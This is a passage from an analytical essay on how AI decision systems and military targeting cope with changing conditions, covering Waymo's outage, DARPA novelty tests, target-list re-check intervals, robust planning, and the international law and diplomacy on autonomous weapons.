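This happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for an answer, and Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

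The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An emergency can therefore increase the need for human help while making the people who provide it harder to reach. Stanford CIS notes that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its solution was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without confirmation. That makes sense when hundreds of requests have the same known cause. An army could likewise update its recognition system to account for a new kind of camouflage, but only after somebody had worked out what was causing the errors.

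A waiting taxi can at least stand still, which is a nuisance but fairly safe. An air-defence battery has no such option.

### Testing under unfamiliar conditions

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to measure how systems cope with surprises. Its SAIL-ON programme studied open-world novelty, which it defined as something that breaks an assumption in the system's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty, from new objects and agents to changed rules, goals and events. Some teams built the surprises and others built software to detect and handle them, so developers could not prepare for tests they had written themselves.

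One test used the board game Monopoly. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. The evaluators changed something during one of the games and kept the change for the rest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports the results for one program and its best competitors:

| Change | Difficulty | Changes detected | Games won | Best competitor's wins |
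|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76% | 64% |
| New class of object | Easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| | Medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| | Hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attributes | Easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| | Medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| | Hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed representation | Easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| | Medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| | Hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The program did better than its competitors in ordinary play and under most changes, but worse than them when the hardest new objects were introduced. A buyer who compared the programs only under normal conditions would have missed this. Detecting a change also didn't guarantee that the program could cope with it. The program detected 48 percent of the hardest new objects but won only 29 percent of the games with them, while it detected 32 percent of the hardest changes in representation and won 82 percent of those games.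 Some changes evidently had little effect on play, and a few helped.

These results are five years old, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems would play. Monopoly is also much simpler than war. The test's method is more useful than its scores because it measures separately whether a system notices a change and whether it still performs well afterwards.

The programme also included a military scenario in which software had to destroy a target. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, a 2023 description of the scenario, gives 1 point for success, 0.5 for a justified decision to abort and 0 for failure. Under this scoring, a program does best by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the designers thought friendly casualties much worse than a missed target and scored failure at −4, the program would do best to attack only when that chance was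 above 90 percent. The scoring therefore contains a judgement about acceptable losses, which a program tuned to it would apply when deployed.

Steier and colleagues recommend testing on segments of real data, which avoids artificial surprises. But their study is meant for headquarters and other large organisations with enough computing power and staff to update their systems regularly, which a unit at the front may not have. An estimated shelf life is also reliable only if conditions keep changing at about the same pace. If a system usually lasts six months and the enemy introduces a new decoy next week, the estimate will be wrong by nearly six months.

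## Time limits, repeated checks and plans for several futures

People who use a system's output need safeguards that still work when the estimate of how long the output will stay valid is wrong. They can set end dates for stored decisions and choose actions whose results would be tolerable even if the forecast fails. Law and military doctrine already require some of these safeguards.

### How often to re-check a list

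Suppose, as before, that a share *r* of the entries on a target list goes wrong each year, so a share 1 − e^(−*rt*) is wrong *t* years after a full check. If the army can tolerate a share *w* of wrong entries, it has to check the list again after

*T* = −ln(1 − *w*) / *r* years.

With 2 percent going wrong each year and 1 percent tolerable, *T* is 0.01005 ÷ 0.02, or about six months.

| Entries that go wrong each year | Re-check if 1% is tolerable | Re-check if 5% is tolerable |
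|---|---|---|
| 1% | every 12 months | every 5 years |
| 2% | every 6 months | every 2½ years |
| 5% | every 10 weeks | every 12 months |
| 50% | every week | every 5 weeks |

The bottom row might describe buildings near a front line, where units keep moving in and out.

An army can estimate *r* only by re-checking some entries. If analysts re-check 200 entries that were right a year ago and find that four are now wrong, the best estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. The right interval could therefore be anywhere from ten weeks to almost two years.

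Checking 1,000 entries every six months, at two hours each, takes 4,000 hours a year, so it needs only two or three analysts. Halving the share of errors considered tolerable doubles the work. But each round finds only about ten errors, so finding one takes about 200 hours, compared with about 17 hours in the first clean-up of a list that nobody had checked for seven years.

The tolerable share should depend on the harm that a wrong entry does. If a check takes *c* hours and a wrong entry does as much harm each year as the loss of *k* working hours, the yearly cost per entry is *c*/*T* for checking plus about *krT*/2 for errors, because an entry that goes wrong stays wrong for half an interval on average. The cheapest interval is

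*T* = √(2*c* / (*kr*)).

If each check takes two hours and *r* is 2 percent, checking every six months is best when *k* is 800 hours. If a wrong entry has a 1 in 100 chance each year of leading to a mistaken strike, setting *k* at 800 hours means treating the strike as equal to a loss of 80,000 hours, or about 45 years of one analyst's work. An army that considers hitting a school worse than that should check more often.

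All this assumes that a check finds the error. In the earlier example, where few analysts looked outside the database, each check had only a 27 percent chance of doing so. At that rate, the share of wrong entries just before each six-monthly check settles at 3.6 percent instead of 1 percent. The share is higher still if analysts miss the same errors every time. Several people reviewed the Minab site over the years without correcting its entry, and more reviews of the same kind might not have helped.

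Somebody also has to decide what happens when an entry expires. The Pentagon's target-development platform reportedly showed users warnings about old entries, which commanders bypassed. A stricter program would block an expired target from reaching a strike planner until an analyst had confirmed it. Protected sites, such as hospitals, should instead keep their status after their entries expire, until somebody shows that their use has changed.

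### When to check sooner

A calendar can't catch a bridge that cracks the day after an inspection. The surveyor in the convoy example wrote "look again after the rains", which is a better instruction than "look again in six months", because it names the event that could make her conclusion wrong. Several kinds of event should prompt an early check:

- Something happens that the entry depends on, such as heavy rain for a bridge or the end of a truce for a road.
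- Somebody reports a contrary observation. The 2019 note about the school would have suspended its entry if the two databases had been linked and had followed this rule.
- A planner moves an entry from a reserve list to tonight's targets, which makes an error far more harmful.
- A drift detector raises an alarm about the data behind the entry.

A check shortly before use is the most valuable. If 2 percent of buildings change use each year, a building checked a week before a strike has only a 0.04 percent chance of having changed since. An army that could check every target this late would hardly need the six-monthly rounds, but that isn't possible with 1,000 targets in a day. It therefore has to do the long checks in advance and use the last days to look for recent changes.

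New entries can disrupt that plan. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before it attacked Iran. Each new entry needs a full first check while analysts are busiest with the old ones.

### What changed after Minab

US Central Command has changed its procedures since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

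A program can compare new satellite pictures with old ones for every entry and automatically flag changes, including in entries that nobody suspects are wrong.

The benefit of a program that flags possible errors depends on how many false alarms it raises. In the earlier example, 130 of a day's 1,000 targets are wrong, and analysts can check 200. If checks catch 90 percent of errors and analysts pick targets at random, about 107 wrong targets get through. Suppose a program flags 80 percent of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the right ones. Analysts can then check all 191 flagged targets, and only about 36 wrong ones get through. If the program flags 40 percent of the right targets instead, there are 452 flags. Analysts can check fewer than half of them, and about 89 wrong targets get through.

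The changes do less to address the other causes. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven cannot by itself correct the military's authoritative databases. Somebody still has to transfer a correction from one system to the other, and nobody did that with the analyst's note in 2019. Until someone transfers the correction, the wrong entry remains available to anyone who uses the database without Maven. Commanders in a hurry can also ignore a new flag as easily as they reportedly ignored the old warnings. And if the program relies on the same old pictures as the entry, a match between the two does not independently confirm that the entry is right.

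There are also fewer people to act on the flags. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that Defence Secretary Hegseth's reversal of the wider programme has contributed to more civilian casualties. The new checks may still be better than February's, since the earlier team did not prevent the strike. But outsiders can't judge the changes because Central Command has not published figures on how many wrong entries the software finds or what analysts do about them.

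### One road or two

Better checks still leave some forecasts wrong. The aid agency can limit the damage by choosing its action differently. Suppose it has to decide whether to send a whole convoy up the north road or split it between the two roads, with these costs on a scale where losing the use of the whole convoy counts as 100:

| | North road stays open | North road closes | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
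| Send every truck north | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Split the convoy | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Regret is the difference between what an action cost and what the best available action would have cost. If the road closes, sending every truck north costs 100 when splitting the convoy would have cost 40, so the regret is 60. Splitting has a regret of 20 if the road stays open and none if it closes. An agency that wants to minimize its worst possible regret will therefore split the convoy, and it doesn't need a forecast to decide.

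An agency that trusts its forecast can compare average costs instead. If *p* is the chance that the road stays open, sending every truck north is better when

100(1 − *p*) < 20*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.75.

So the officer only needs to know whether the chance is above 75 percent, not whether it is 85 or 95, and a rough forecast can often settle that. But the break-even point depends on the costs. If the armed group keeps the trucks it stops, so that a closure costs 500 with a full convoy and 200 with a split one, the break-even point rises to about 94 percent.

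Choosing by worst regret also has a weakness, because the choice depends on which possibilities the planner compares. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an open road at 60 and 95 percent, and the agency can't tell who is right. If 60 is right, the average loss is 12 higher when every truck goes north than when the convoy splits. If 95 is right, the average loss is 16 higher when the convoy splits. Sending every truck north has the smaller worst regret across the two forecasts. But splitting has the smaller worst regret if the planner directly compares the two outcomes, an open road and a closed one. A planner who calls an option "robust" should therefore state the range of possibilities compared.

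### Planning for many futures

Robust decision making applies this kind of comparison to large plans. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, rather than agreeing on a forecast first and then looking for the best plan, as they usually do. They look for what the plan's failures have in common, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. This shows when each plan fails and what it would cost to protect against that, but people still have to choose between the plans.

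For the convoy, the analysts might vary the chance of a closure, the number of trucks lost and the travel time by the river road. They would probably find that the "every truck north" plan does badly whenever the armed group keeps trucks. The agency would then know to watch for signs that the group is keeping trucks, even if it couldn't forecast this.

In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), a method that James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show an assumption failing. A useful signpost for the agency would be "a stopped truck has not come back within a day", which is easy to observe. The agency can also attach an action to it, such as splitting every convoy from then on, so that a busy person doesn't dismiss it as just another warning.

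Signposts are most useful when the agency can still change course, which is a reason to prefer reversible steps. Suppose a scout car drives an hour ahead of the convoy, and waiting for it counts as a loss of 5. If the road is closed, the scout notices in time in 80 percent of cases and the trucks turn back to the river road, which adds a loss of 20. In the other 20 percent, the convoy is caught and loses 100. The expected loss is 5 if the road is open and 5 + 16 + 20 = 41 if it is closed. At a 75 percent chance of an open road, that averages 14, against 25 for either of the other two plans. Sending the convoy down the road without a scout is better only when the chance that it is open is above 92 percent. This calculation leaves out the danger to the scout, which may be the strongest objection to the plan.

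Good evidence shows that governments use these methods. The US Bureau of Reclamation and RAND applied robust decision making to Colorado River water supplies in a study finished in 2012. London's flood-defence plan, Thames Estuary 2100, relies on monitoring and regular reviews instead of a single sea-level forecast. After a ten-year review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Lempert, Drake Warren and colleagues tried robust decision making on munitions stocks in *Defense Resource Planning Under Deep Uncertainty* (2016).

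Evidence that the methods lead to better results is much weaker. Nobody can compare how the Colorado River would fare with and without such a plan, and most of these plans cover decades, so results are slow to appear. The methods also suit slow decisions supported by a good computer model. A logistics officer making a decision at half past six in the morning has neither the time nor the model, so analysts would have to do the work beforehand and give her a few signposts to watch.

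Some robust actions work even against dangers that nobody listed. Splitting a convoy between two roads helps if the north road closes, whether the cause is a militia, a funeral or a cracked bridge. It fails only if something such as a flood closes both roads at once.

### When caution costs lives

Caution harms people too, and they are harder to count. If the north road is open 96 percent of the time, the average loss is 400 for 100 full convoys and 2,080 for 100 split ones. The extra loss is food that arrives late. If some of the people waiting are starving, always splitting convoys could kill more of them than the occasional roadblock would.

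A check before firing is worth making only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. In 2003, Patriot units that needed permission for every shot could no longer reliably stop ballistic missiles. Suppose an army finds a mobile rocket launcher, and waiting an hour to check the target gives the launcher a 20 percent chance of firing a salvo that would kill ten people. The delay would lead to two deaths on average. If the check has a 3 percent chance of preventing a mistaken strike that would kill 30, it would save 0.9 lives on average, so the army should not wait. The same check is worth making for a building that has been on a target list for seven years and threatens nobody that day, because an hour's delay would do almost no harm.

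The objection is therefore strong against a uniform rule of caution but weak against checking fixed targets. The ICRC, in its observations on decision-support systems, cites US Army guidance that treats "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Armies have time to be patient with some targets but not others, and it would help if their software showed which targets allow it.

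### The legal duty to verify and to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also tells commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

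Much depends on the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander with 1,000 targets and 50 analysts could say that checking every entry was not possible. That excuse is weak for a fixed building struck on the first morning of the war if the attacker chose the start date and the number of targets, and so largely created those circumstances.

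The duty to cancel an attack also has a gap, because it applies when a reason to cancel "becomes apparent", which won't happen if nobody looks at the target again after approving it. Re-check intervals and signposts would prompt people to look again, although Article 57 mentions neither.

Software complicates both duties. Commanders have to consider the information available from all sources, and the ICRC thinks a single system's output is unlikely to be enough to decide whether a target is lawful. It wants systems that let users compare an output with another source and give them time to think. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) considers the harder case where an army delegates the selection of targets to the weapon and nobody looks at the particular target before the weapon attacks it. People then have to do the verification earlier, using what they know about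 the weapon and the place where they release it, and that knowledge becomes less current while the weapon searches.

### Limits on time, area and target

The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons would limit how outdated the weapons' predictions or decision rules can become. The ICRC (2022) proposed limits on how long such a weapon may operate, over what area and at what scale. It also suggested restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting use to places without civilians, and having people supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. The ICRC (2026) would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable and those that target people directly.

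Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces the chance that it will encounter civilians who entered the area after a commander confirmed it was empty. Suppose the chance of civilians entering is 2 percent an hour. A weapon that searches for half an hour has a 1 percent chance of encountering them, compared with 18 percent for one that searches for ten hours. Doubling the area would roughly double the hourly chance, so limits on time and area can partly substitute for each other.

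These limits would mostly preserve what militaries have done until now. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. But it warns that militaries are loosening these constraints, and that swarms and AI in targeting strain them further.

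Limits on the type of target don't prevent misidentification. The Patriot crews in 2003 were supervising a weapon meant for missiles, which are military by nature, and still shot down a British jet. To address such cases, limits on the situations in which a weapon can be used would have to cover friendly aircraft as well as civilians.

### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

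Several of its provisions deal with changing conditions. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Changes after fielding, including those from machine learning, require new tests, which is sensible but slows retraining.

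The directive also requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, probably including air-defence batteries such as the Patriot, are exempt from it. Because the directive is about weapons, it does little to govern software that helps people compile target lists.

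OpenAI cited the 2023 version of the directive when it described its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, which suggests the directive was still in force then. It is department policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. The group could recommend changing the directive, and other countries can't rely on the text staying the same.

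### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Like the ICRC's proposals, an expert group's draft from December 2025 (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) said that states should limit what types of target a weapon can engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times.

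The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and calls for control and human judgement, but several states regretted its omissions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Brazil complained that the report no longer mentioned the need for reliable and predictable weapons, or for traceability in their use. Brazil also thought the report had weakened the language on prohibitions. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The cuts were significant because the earlier drafts' language on reliability covered weapons that work in testing but fail under new conditions. Even the agreed elements are not binding, as Turkey emphasised in another United Nations transcript.

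The next step was a review conference in November. According to Bot Mutiny, a group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted the conference to order negotiations, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a decision to negotiate a treaty.

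*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of bargaining. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

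The states that resist new binding rules, or want to wait, give different reasons:

- Russia holds that existing law fully applies to these weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It expects them to reduce harm in some situations, and wants each state to decide how people will control them.
- The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegate said that experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies, and proposed that states exchange information about their own practice.
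- India wants rules that neither hold back legitimate research nor stigmatise new technology, and that allow for states' different security situations.
- Singapore would like binding rules eventually, but argues that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

Russia's first argument has some force, because Article 57 already covered the strike on the school and the failure was in complying with it. But Article 57 requires "everything feasible", a standard that people usually apply to their own side's conduct. An inspector or a court could check a fixed rule, such as a limit on hours or area, against a weapon's logs. Singapore's argument is harder to answer. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as Løvold urges, but the United States and Russia would probably not sign it.

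A treaty could also go out of date. If drones and defences in Ukraine change every two weeks to three months, as estimated, they will change between eight and 52 times while the experts draft their text. Fixed limits in minutes or kilometres would become outdated. The ICRC's approach avoids much of this problem by requiring limits on each use but letting the commander set them for the conditions at the time.

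Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied at Minab. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines such weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and at Minab people approved a target from an old list.
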